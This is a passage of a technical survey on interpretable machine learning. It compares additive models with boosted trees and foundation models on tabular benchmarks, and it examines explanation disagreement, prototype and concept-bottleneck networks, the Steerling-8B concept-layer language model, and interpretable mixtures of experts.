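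The heart attack survey fits this description. Earlier studies of such surveys reported an AUC of about 0.89, where the AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed an earlier diagnosis of coronary disease and a chest scan, two features that tend to be consequences of heart disease, and the AUC of all ten of their models fell by about 0.05. Without those features, an EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439, and TabICL, a large pretrained network, 0.8440. The choice of features affected AUC about ten times as much as the choice of model.

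However, logistic regression reached 0.8405 on the same data. If a linear model does nearly as well as everything else, the data contain few patterns that only a more complicated model could capture. Broader comparisons are a harder test for additive models.

### Where the gap is small and where it isn't

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of models on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. Its leaderboard uses Elo ratings, in which a model gains points by doing better than another on a dataset. With tuned settings, CatBoost was rated 1475, XGBoost 1409, the EBM 1236 and linear models 882. By the usual Elo formula, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets, and the EBM should beat a linear model on about 88%.

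Ratings don't show how much better a model is. The test AUCs of the tuned models on five of the datasets do:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious payment problems of borrowers | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Bank customers who leave | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.870 |
| "Is this a good customer?" | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.743 |
| Hospital patients with diabetes | 0.648 | 0.662 | 0.671 |
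| Access requests by Amazon employees | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.883 |

For the borrowers and the departing bank customers, the EBM achieves most of CatBoost's improvement over logistic regression. For Amazon's access requests, it does slightly worse than logistic regression and far worse than CatBoost. Most features in that dataset are codes for managers, roles and resources, which CatBoost has special methods for handling. XGBoost and LightGBM, which are also black boxes, reached only 0.859 and 0.850. Much of the gap between the EBM and CatBoost on this dataset therefore has little to do with readability.

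Across all 51 datasets, the best method's error was on average 15.0% lower than the tuned EBM's, compared with 7.8% lower than CatBoost's. This difference is substantial, but a hospital might accept it for a model that doctors can inspect. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, finds that the two kinds of model perform similarly in many published analyses. Neural networks did better on larger datasets with more features, but that advantage has shrunk over time.

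Dimitriadis and colleagues reached a more favourable result with their own spline-based GA²M. On a benchmark of 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. To test the models under a change in conditions, they also took 22 datasets, removed a connected region from the training data, such as a certain range of several features, and tested the models only on cases from that region. The GA²M lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22, with a median difference of about 0.12 in R².

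This matters for a hospital whose future patients differ from its past ones, but the 22 datasets were what remained after the researchers excluded several groups, including datasets on which both models failed. The advantage may also come more from the smoothness of the splines than from adding up terms. An EBM may not share it, because its curves consist of steps, like LightGBM's trees.

The strongest competitors have changed since TabArena began. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance on many other tables, so they can predict a new table's outcomes without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) calls their processing opaque, although its experiments found some interpretable structure inside. *TabAbax* (2026) presents a later version of the TabArena leaderboard with 99 methods, where TabPFN-3.5 has a rating of 1859 and TabICLv2, a successor to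 the network in the heart attack study, has 1561. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports almost the same ratings. The gap implies that TabPFN-3.5 would beat TabICLv2 on about 85% of datasets.

These ratings can't be compared with the EBM's from 2025, because the competing models are different. But newer foundation models also beat boosted trees in areas where readable models have done well. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. So the gap between additive models and the best black boxes has probably widened on average, and a comparison from 2025 may no longer hold for banks.

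A bank can quickly measure the accuracy gap on its own data. An EBM with default settings needed about five seconds of training per 1,000 cases in TabArena, and tuning raised its rating only from 1202 to 1236. Foundation models can also be slow to run. In the heart attack study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

### Equally good models with different reasons

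The Rashomon set also limits what people can learn from a readable model. If many models predict equally well, a faithful explanation of one reveals little about how the others work, and even less about what causes the outcome. For example, a reader can see exactly why one rule list predicts rearrest for a defendant, but another equally accurate list may use different features.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, mostly in business research, and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. One paper, for example, used SHAP scores to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. In simulations with known relationships, explanations could get a feature's direction or relative importance wrong even when the model was accurate. The main cause among the data's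 properties was correlation between features.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested how often SHAP explanations differ between models that make the same prediction. The study trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and logistic regression on 24 datasets. It then compared SHAP scores between pairs of models, using only test cases for which all five predicted the same class. In 76.8% of these comparisons, the two models differed in at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common.

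The 76.8% is less dramatic than it sounds, because swapping the third and fourth features is enough to count as a difference. With 20 features, two unrelated lists of three would have nothing in common about 60% of the time, so a rate of 8.0% suggests that the models mostly used overlapping information. Two models also count as making the same prediction when one puts a defendant's risk at 51% and the other at 99%, because both predict rearrest. Accuracy differed too, averaging 79.2% for logistic regression and between 81.8% and 82.7% for the other models.

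Thackshanaramana attributes the differences mainly to the type of model. Among pairs of a tree-based model and logistic regression, 87.6% differed in a top-three feature. But given the overall rate of 76.8%, about 70% of the pairs of tree-based models must have differed too. In a separate experiment, XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly, but XGBoost makes no random choices with default settings, so these were probably the same model trained twice.

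The study also used different explainers, TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and the two can fill in absent features in different ways. On census data about income, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. The relationship feature includes the categories "husband" and "wife", so both models may have used a person's sex, but an auditor looking for the word "sex" would find it only in logistic regression's list.

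These problems make the exact percentage unreliable, but the general finding is credible. A refused borrower wants to know why the bank's own model refused the loan, and the other models don't change that answer. But if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, the borrower may have grounds to ask why the bank chose this one. A researcher who wants to know what makes people default needs to compare several good models, and should treat a reason that appears in only one of them as a guess.

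Such a comparison can also identify doubtful cases. Thackshanaramana averaged the rank correlations between four models' explanations of a case and checked whether a fifth agreed. The fifth agreed 89.2% of the time when the average was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. Wang and colleagues also found that explanations were closer to the true relationships when equally accurate models agreed on them. But models trained on the same data can share a mistake. For example, all of them would probably have learned that asthma protects against pneumonia.

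### Curves that aren't unique

Several equally good models can exist even within a single additive formula. Suppose again that passed quizzes and clicks on quizzes are always equal. The following three models then make identical predictions for every student in the data:

- 3 · quizzes
- 1 · quizzes + 2 · clicks
- 5 · quizzes − 2 · clicks

A teacher who reads the third model would conclude that clicking on a quiz lowers a student's score. All three models are fully readable, and each is an accurate account of its own calculation. Their predictions differ only for a new kind of student. For example, for a student who clicks on a quiz but doesn't pass it, they predict 0, 2 and −2 points. Real features rarely match exactly, but when they are strongly correlated, the data contain few cases that could distinguish the models. The curves then depend heavily on the fitting method. An EBM, which fits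 the features in turn using small steps, tends to split the effect between them.

Pair terms add another ambiguity, because a model can move part of a pair's effect into the two single curves without changing any prediction. If students average two sessions of three hours, the study points can take either of these forms:

x₁·x₂ = 6 + 3(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 3) + (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3)

For the student with one session of four hours, the left-hand side gives 4 points to the pair. The right-hand side starts from 6 and adds −3 for sessions, +2 for hours and −1 for the pair. Software usually uses a form like the second, so that each term measures a difference from the average. The terms depend on which students the average includes, much as Shapley values depend on a baseline. A hospital that compares a patient's terms across two models should check that both models average over the same patients.

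Curves can also look more certain than they are. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of their curves and surfaces had sharp bends in regions without data, and they plot the data points alongside the curves to show this. Uncertainty bands may not help if they are too narrow. In one simulation in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026), 95% intervals for an EBM, made by refitting the model on 250 resampled versions of the data, contained the true values only 29% of the time. The paper's own method reached 95%, with intervals almost seven times as wide.

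Finally, readability declines as the number of terms grows. The GA²M of Dimitriadis and colleagues includes every pair of features. Swamy's 45 student features would require 45 curves and 990 surfaces, and a five-week table of 225 numbers would require 25,200 surfaces. An EBM includes only the highest-ranked pairs, which makes it shorter but may reduce its accuracy. Software can also show a teacher only the ten largest terms for one student, but many small terms can together outweigh a large one. If 500 hidden terms each add 0.01 to the score, they add 5 in total, and the ten terms shown no longer account for the prediction.

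## Prototypes and concept layers, from image classifiers to language models

Additive models and rule lists work well when each feature already means something to a person. A reader can interpret a curve for passed quizzes, but not one for the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph. A readable model for images or text therefore has to build meaningful units from the raw input before making a prediction. Researchers have used three kinds of units: typical examples, concepts that people named in advance, and concepts that the network finds on its own. More recently, they have built such units into language models.

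### Matching parts of a photograph to learned examples

ProtoPNet, the subject of *This Looks Like That* (2018), classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. For a bird, the explanation might be that this wing looks like that wing. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes the steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of patches, with a list of numbers describing each patch.
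2. ProtoPNet compares every patch with its prototypes, which are lists of numbers of the same length that it learned during training. It computes the squared distance between the two lists.
3. It converts the smallest distance for each prototype into a similarity score.
4. A final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each class, and the model converts the totals into probabilities.
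5. To show a person what a prototype stands for, the software finds the training photograph with the closest patch and highlights that patch.

ProtoPNet computes the similarity from the squared distance d² as

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. Suppose a photograph scores 2.4 and 0.7 on two sparrow prototypes and 0.7 and 0.4 on two wren prototypes, all with a weight of 1. The totals are 3.1 and 1.1, so the model gives the sparrow a probability of 88%. A reader can follow this sum just as in an additive model.

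In 2018, ProtoPNet came within 3% of the accuracy of the ordinary networks it was built from on photographs of 196 car models. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 91.4%, within the 91.3% to 92.8% range of leading models at the time, but the combined version gives the reader three sets of prototypes to examine.

The best-known objection, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2021, is that a small distance between two lists of numbers doesn't guarantee that the patches look alike to a person. They distorted ProtoPNet's comparisons with deliberately crafted changes to photographs, and even with the faint traces that JPEG compression leaves. The network still adds up the similarities correctly in such cases, but someone who sees two matching wings will assume that the colour or shape matched, when the network may have responded to the compression.

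One response is to explain the prototypes, as *This Looks Like That, Because ...* does with a method that describes what a learned prototype responds to. This helps viewers who can't tell whether colour or shape produced a match, but it also adds a post-hoc explainer to a model that was meant not to need one. Other researchers changed the prototypes. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) lists versions that use larger patches, patches of varying size and position, or evidence against a class, and proposes another design that aims to keep the full accuracy of the underlying network. These changes make prototypes more flexible, but a patch can still match for a reason viewers wouldn't expect.

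### Naming the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model uses units that people have already named. It first predicts the concepts and then predicts the outcome from the concepts alone:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

Here x is the image, c is the list of concept scores and y is the outcome. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, where the outcome was the severity of arthritis. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same x-rays and ten concepts that doctors can use to assess severity themselves. When the two stages learn together, training minimises

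prediction error + λ · concept error

where λ sets how closely the concept scores must match the labels people supplied.

Suppose the second stage computes the grade as 0.8 times a score for bone spurs plus 0.6 times a score for narrowing of the joint, using invented weights. The network scores the spurs at 1 and the narrowing at 2, so the grade is 2.0. If a radiologist sees that the spurs should be scored 3 and corrects the score, the grade becomes 3.6. With an ordinary network and an explainer, the radiologist could disagree with the grade but would have no spur score to correct.

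In 2020 *Concept Bottleneck Models* reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on the x-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. But people had to label the concepts in the training data, which is expensive, and the second stage can use only the concepts they labeled.

The network can bypass that limit. In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. For example, if two species both have red wings, the network could score "red wing" at 0.90 for one and 0.92 for the other. A person reads both scores as "yes", while the second stage uses the difference to tell the species apart. Training encourages this because the difference reduces the prediction error and hardly affects the concept error, which had a weight λ of only 0.01 in the bird experiments.

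Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a person changes a concept's value from 0.92 to 1, the value becomes correct, but the extra information encoded in 0.92 is lost and the prediction may get worse.

The labels can make the problem harder to notice. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* points out that in the bird data, all training photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so a bird whose wing is hidden can still be labelled "red wing". A network can therefore score well by recognising the species first and then predicting its concepts, which reverses the intended order. This shortcut works less well on the x-ray data, because two patients with the same grade can have different concept labels.

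Training the two stages separately removes the training pressure to leak information, because the second stage learns from the true concept labels rather than the network's scores. However, the second stage is then not trained to handle the first stage's mistakes. The concept embedding model instead represents each concept with a list of numbers to recover accuracy lost to the bottleneck, but this leaves more room for hidden information.

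*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several of these designs on synthetic pictures of robots, where the researchers knew which concept the models lacked. A simple classifier could recover the missing concept, the shape of the robots' feet, from the concept embedding model with 99% accuracy for foot types the model had not seen. A classifier fitted only on familiar foot types was 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The information had leaked into the named concepts, but the model made little use of it.

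Corrections helped less than the knee example suggests. For most models, they raised accuracy when the concepts were the true ones or a discovered set, but could lower it when an automated method had supplied the concepts. Even with perfect corrections to the discovered set, none of the models beat an ordinary deep network. In one design, a correction replaces the numbers representing a concept with one of two learned lists, for "present" or "absent". If the network never learned to recognise the concept, the two lists are nearly identical, so the correction changes almost nothing.

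### Learning the concepts and their weights together

Self-explaining neural networks, or SENN, need no concept labels. They were introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). According to *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025), a SENN has three modules. One extracts the concepts h(x), another produces a weight θ(x) for each concept, and the last combines them:

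f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + θ₂(x)·h₂(x) + …

Each product is one concept's contribution. The formula resembles a linear model, except that the weights can change from case to case. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) notes that without further restrictions, such a model is no more interpretable than an ordinary network.

The example of the student with one four-hour session and one passed quiz shows why. The formula x₁·x₂ + 3·x₃ gives 7 points, and a SENN that uses the three features as its concepts could reach 7 with the weights (4, 0, 3), (0, 1, 3) or (7, 0, 0). In the first set, the four study points come from sessions. In the second, they come from hours, and in the third, all seven points come from sessions. Each set would be a correct account of how the network added up its answer.

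SENN therefore adds a penalty during training. When the concepts are the features themselves, it is the distance between the weights and the gradient:

penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

The student's gradient is (4, 1, 3), so the penalties are 1, 4 and about 4.4, and training favours the first set of weights. Those weights roughly describe the effect of a small change, and similar students get similar explanations. No weights can make the penalty zero here, because contributions that matched the slopes would add up to 11 points, as they did for gradient times input. A strong penalty therefore pushes the network towards functions that are almost linear around each case.

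In 2018, accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, dropped only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one tested. On the COMPAS data, SENN reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reached 78.56%, which was normal for a network of its size but well below the best image classifiers of the time.

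Nobody chooses the concepts, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one means. This is manageable for strokes in a digit but much harder for street scenes. *C-SENN* (Sawada, 2022) reports that the concepts become less interpretable in settings such as autonomous driving. Sawada added contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar descriptions to altered copies of one image and different descriptions to different images, and found the concepts easier to interpret. *Q-SENN* (2023) also reports that the original lacks accuracy and does not work on complex data beyond MNIST. It connects each class to only a few concepts, restricts the weights to a few allowed values, and works on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This deals with much of the accuracy problem, but the concepts still have no names, so a person can misread them.

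### A concept layer inside a language model

A bird classifier needs about a hundred concepts, while a general language model needs concepts for any subject it might write about. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to cover this range with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. The model is trained to fill in hidden tokens, which are words or parts of words. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in each block step by step.

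The concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that chooses the tokens. The main network produces a list of numbers h for each position, and the layer splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The part k is a weighted sum of named concepts, u is a weighted sum of concepts the model discovered itself, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of every possible token y splits in the same way:

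score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y holds the final layer's weights for that token. Suppose the token "guilty" has a score of 3.8. The layer might attribute 2.5 of this to the named concept "criminal trials", 1.0 to discovered concepts and 0.3 to the remainder.

Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 discovered ones, but after the second phase of training it uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts at each position. Guide Labs interprets a discovered concept by looking at the tokens whose scores the concept raises most, as described in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*.

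Named concepts get their meaning from labels on short passages, usually of about 150 tokens. A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in the passage but not where, so training combines the model's estimates for the separate positions:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If the estimates for three positions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is 64%. Training then compares this with the label.

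Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients to connect an output to the words of the prompt, with the mask token as the baseline. This is a better choice than the usual zeros because masked tokens appear throughout training, and the model learns to treat them as missing information. However, integrated gradients also uses points between masked and visible tokens, which don't occur in training. As with other baselines, the scores also don't show what a different word would have done.

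The link to training data is looser. The software converts a passage of output into a list of numbers and searches about 11 billion training passages for the most similar ones. Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity and not influence, because estimating influence would take too much computation at this scale. The stored lists also come from a different network, so a small additional network translates between the two. A user who finds a similar passage learns that the training data contained such text, but not whether the model would have answered differently without it.

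### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with ordinary models of similar size and with LLaDA, which, like Steerling-8B, fills in hidden tokens. The table gives average scores on seven tests before instruction training and on six tests after it.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
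| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B is about 11% below the average of the other six models, but those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, it is about 26% below the average of the other five. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones would be harder to match.

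The table can't show how much of the gap the concept layer causes. Madsen and colleagues found that their main training run contained too little mathematics and code and hid too many tokens in its later stages. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak during that run, and a second phase of training reversed the drop.

For a fairer comparison, they trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same text. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. Training the smaller concept models took between 10¹⁹ and about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, while Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²², roughly 250 times as many as the largest of them. The trend from the smaller concept models predicted Steerling-8B's loss, a measure of its error on hidden tokens, fairly well (2.61, against an actual 2.72). This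 tests the trend only for models with the layer, and comparing Steerling-8B with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, would test the layer's effect on performance more directly.

The remainder ε matters for accuracy. In a test with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, removing it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so this removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder and measured how much of each score the concepts account for:

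share = (|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |remainder|)

The average share was 0.876 before instruction training and 0.893 after. These figures combine named and discovered concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction passes through the named ones.

The absolute values can also make the remainder look less important than it is. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1, the share is 0.9, but the token's score is 2 and half of that comes from the remainder.

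### Smaller concept lists and sparser networks

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Chung-En Sun and colleagues built language models with a concept layer for narrower purposes. They built text classifiers, which they reported were competitive with ordinary ones, and a version that generates text. Madsen and colleagues note that the concepts came from ChatGPT and suited particular collections of reviews and news, with categories such as sport and business. Such a list is easier to check than one with 33,732 entries, but it is too narrow for a model that also writes code and mathematics.

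Some language models also use prototypes. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, a 2026 design that builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. PRISM therefore links a prediction to training data as part of computing it, while Steerling-8B uses a separate search.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the inside of the network readable instead. They trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything the model didn't need for a simple task, which left a small circuit whose neurons often matched natural concepts.

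Steerling-8B's concept layer shows the strength of each concept but not how the 32 main layers computed it. A sparse circuit shows how the parts produce an answer, but people have to work out what each part means, one task at a time. The loss of ability is also clearer with sparse circuits, as Gao and colleagues found that sparser models were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult.

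### What the architecture guarantees and what depends on the labels

Steerling-8B's architecture guarantees that the contributions add up to the score. It also guarantees the effect of a change within the concept layer, which no explainer for an ordinary network does. If someone raises a concept's strength from 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves the other terms alone, every token's score changes by 0.3 times that concept's fixed effect on the token.

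However, the sum alone proves little, because the remainder is whatever is left over, so the contributions would add up even if the concepts were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant remainder would make the decomposition exact but uninformative, so they report the share and weaken the remainder during training.

When Guide Labs announced its model in *Steerling-8B* (2026), a forum post with the same title raised a related worry that training the concept strengths to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do enter the final sum, which partly answers this worry, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers used them to reach the decision. Those layers could select a word for some other reason and then activate the concepts that usually accompany it.

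The concept name "criminal trials" is accurate only if the training labels are, and those labels were generated automatically. A language model attached about 500 million tags to 44 million passages. Software grouped the tags into clusters, the language model named them, and the team merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then labelled the whole training text. If this network often applied "criminal trials" to passages about immigration, the model trained on its labels would learn that association, and the concept contributions would still add up exactly.

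Madsen and colleagues tested the names with people. Nine annotators saw only the most typical words for 100 concepts, and reported a recognisable idea in 55% of their answers. For 34 concepts, people then rated how well different names fitted the words, from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the word lists, but it is less certain that the labels suit the passages. A language model rated how relevant the smaller network's labels were to new passages, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where a score of 2 already counted as a success.

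Leakage also remains possible. During training, the team sometimes replaced the model's concept estimates with the labels so that the final step would learn to use the concepts as labelled. When they phased this out entirely in a small test model, its language ability didn't suffer, but a rating of how well the concepts' top tokens matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching about 3.7. Ordinary accuracy measures would not have shown this difference. A separate penalty discourages the discovered concepts from duplicating the named ones, but it doesn't stop a named concept from carrying extra information.

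The most direct way to test a concept's name is to strengthen the concept and see what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues did this with 72 random concepts and had a language model score the results from 0 to 2. After the main training run, strengthening a concept raised its average score from 0.03 to 1.07, so the names did predict much of what the concepts do. Some of the less common concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. Further training, which included practice at responding to such changes, raised the average score for strengthened concepts to 1.25. The language model that scored the results had also named the concepts, so people would need to repeat the scoring to rule out the possibility that it misunderstood the names in the same way both times.

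## Mixtures of experts built to be read

A concept layer makes the last step of a large network readable, but the layers before it stay opaque. Another approach divides the network into smaller models and shows which of them produced a prediction. Such a model is called a mixture of experts. Each expert is a sub-model, and a gate decides how much weight each expert gets for a given case:

f(x) = G₁(x)·f₁(x) + G₂(x)·f₂(x) + …

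Here fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is its weight. An expert with a weight of zero contributes nothing, so a list of the experts with nonzero weights can serve as an explanation. How much the list explains depends on what the experts are and how the gate selects them.

### Why dividing a network does not make it readable

Most large mixtures of experts exist to save computation. Mixtral, a language model, has eight experts in each layer and uses only two of them for each token. That allows 28 pairs per layer, so a token could take about 3 × 10¹⁴ routes through ten such layers. Each expert is also a neural network, and its inputs are numbers from the previous layer, not words. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpretCC* that choosing experts layer by layer makes a model much harder to interpret than choosing them once for the whole prediction.

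Some of these experts specialise in something recognisable, such as a part of speech or pictures of wheeled vehicles, but others handle inputs that have nothing in common. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an image classifier with 32 experts, one of which processed images of alligators, limousines and a quilt. In a version with 256 experts, many handled only one class of image or a few similar classes.

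A layer with N experts, each turning I inputs into O outputs, normally needs N·I·O weights. The multilinear design builds all the experts from R shared patterns and stores only R·(N + I + O) numbers. With 256 experts, 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 512 patterns, this reduces 151 million weights to about 0.9 million. The specialised experts also made the network easier to edit. In a classifier of celebrity portraits, correcting particular combinations of experts reduced a demographic bias.

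They also trained GPT-2-style language models with these layers and report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary models, for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The evidence of specialisation in the language models, though, comes from looking at examples. The gates still work token by token in every layer, so explaining why the model wrote a word requires following the computation through all the layers.

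### Simple experts for different cases

A single gate that chooses once for the whole prediction is easier to follow. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) uses one to send each case to one simple expert, which is a linear model or a shallow decision tree. A linear model may fit a small group of cases well even if it fits the whole dataset badly. The gate is a linear model or a neural network.

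If the gate is linear too, the whole model can be short enough to print. One model for electricity data predicts the next value from three earlier ones, x₁, x₂ and x₃, numbered backwards in time. Its two experts are

- Expert A: −0.049x₁ − 0.29x₂ + 1.17x₃
- Expert B: −0.081x₁ − 0.23x₂ + 1.13x₃

The gate gives each expert a score. Subtracting one score from the other shows that it chooses expert A when

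−0.02x₁ − 0.08x₂ + 0.82x₃ + 0.15e_A − 0.11e_B > 0

where e_A and e_B are the experts' recent errors. The choice depends mostly on x₃. The experts are also nearly the same. If all three earlier values are 1, they predict 0.831 and 0.819. And the gate is more likely to choose an expert after that expert has made a larger error, which is the opposite of what one would expect. It may reflect a real pattern in the data or an accident of training, but a developer can see it and look into it.

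During training, experts that improve early tend to get more cases and improve further, while the others go unused. Ismail and colleagues add a penalty for neglected experts and another for experts that give similar outputs. They then freeze the experts and train only the gate in a second round.

The test of the design used sales figures from a chain of shops, with 30 features and 20 experts. The table gives the typical size of the error (root mean squared error) for the tree-based versions.

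| Model | Cases sent to a readable expert | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | 100% | 1181 |
| Readable gate, tree experts | 100% | 821 |
| Neural gate, tree experts | 100% | 548 |
| Readable gate, trees plus a neural network | 40% | 487 |
| Neural gate, trees plus a neural network | 43% | 452 |
| One neural network | 0% | 458 |

The versions with an added neural network send difficult cases to it and the rest to the trees. With a neural gate, the trees can handle 43% of the cases without any loss of accuracy. A manager could then read how the trees computed those forecasts, but not why the gate judged the cases easy. The other 57% of forecasts come from the neural network, which is a black box. With a readable gate and linear experts, 18% of the cases went to a readable expert, with an error of 453. Making everything readable raised the error to 821, which is 79% higher than the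 neural network's.

The fully readable version did much better at forecasting time series such as electricity use and climate, where it had the lowest or tied-lowest error in 16 of 27 comparisons. But a single linear regression beat all four neural networks in 18 of the 27, so these data were well suited to simple models.

Ismail and colleagues also asked 15 people to predict whether a sales forecast would rise, fall or stay the same after a change to the inputs. Over 77 examples, people were right 69% of the time with the mixture's explanations and 42% of the time with SHAP explanations of a neural network, compared with 33% for guessing. The explanations described different models, so the gap may be partly because the linear experts are easier to predict than the network.

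### Experts of different kinds

*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, August 2026) extends an earlier mixture in which every expert was a small decision tree. A tree splits the data on one feature at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a slanted boundary. The new mixture adds linear support vector machines, which separate classes with a straight boundary, and quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and can produce curved boundaries.

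The gate is linear, and training alternates between two steps. It first estimates how responsible each expert is for each case:

responsibilityⱼ = gⱼ·pⱼ / (g₁p₁ + g₂p₂ + g₃p₃)

Here gⱼ is the gate's weight for expert j, and pⱼ is the probability expert j assigns to the correct class. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the responsibilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.06. The second step refits each expert, weighting each case by the expert's responsibility for it, and adjusts the gate to match the responsibilities.

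On eight real datasets, the mixture was about as accurate as the trees-only version. A random forest was clearly more accurate on two of them, with 80% against 73% on sonar signals and 99% against 94% on wines. On several datasets, the gate sent almost all cases to one expert, including 90% to the support vector machine in census data on income and every case to the tree in a control task.

Whenever one expert's share exceeded 90%, Chatterjee and colleagues also trained that expert alone and reported whichever accuracy was higher, which inflates the mixture's reported accuracy. The mixture's clearest gains over trees, of three to five percentage points, came on artificial datasets where the gate used only quadratic discriminant analysis, so that method alone would have been enough. Where the gate used several kinds of expert, the best version of the mixture beat the best trees-only version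 by at most one point. A developer who sees the mixture collapse to one expert still learns that a simpler model will do.

The parts are also less readable than their names suggest. The census data have 103 features, so a gate for three experts has 208 free weights. The sonar data have 60 features, so quadratic discriminant analysis estimates 1,830 variances and covariances per class. Chatterjee and colleagues say they have not assessed the explanations with people.

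### InterpretCC: experts for groups of features

InterpretCC, which comes in two versions, divides the features instead of the cases. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* presents it as part of a move away from post-hoc explainers.

Feature gating hides most of the features from the network that makes the prediction. A separate gate network reads all of them and gives each one a score a. During training, the software converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

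m = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + g₁ − g₂))

where g₁ and g₂ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, which gives this step its name, the Gumbel-softmax trick. The prediction network sees a feature only if m exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a feature with a score of 1.5 passes in about 82% of random draws, so training tries the prediction both with and without it. A penalty on the size of the mask pushes the gate towards using few features.

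Group routing applies the same idea to groups of features that people define. Each group has its own expert, a neural network that takes only that group's features as input. For the online courses, Swamy and colleagues tried three groupings: one based on the research papers that had proposed the features, one based on patterns from learning science such as effort and regularity, and one suggested by GPT-4. For text, they sorted words into the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal library system.

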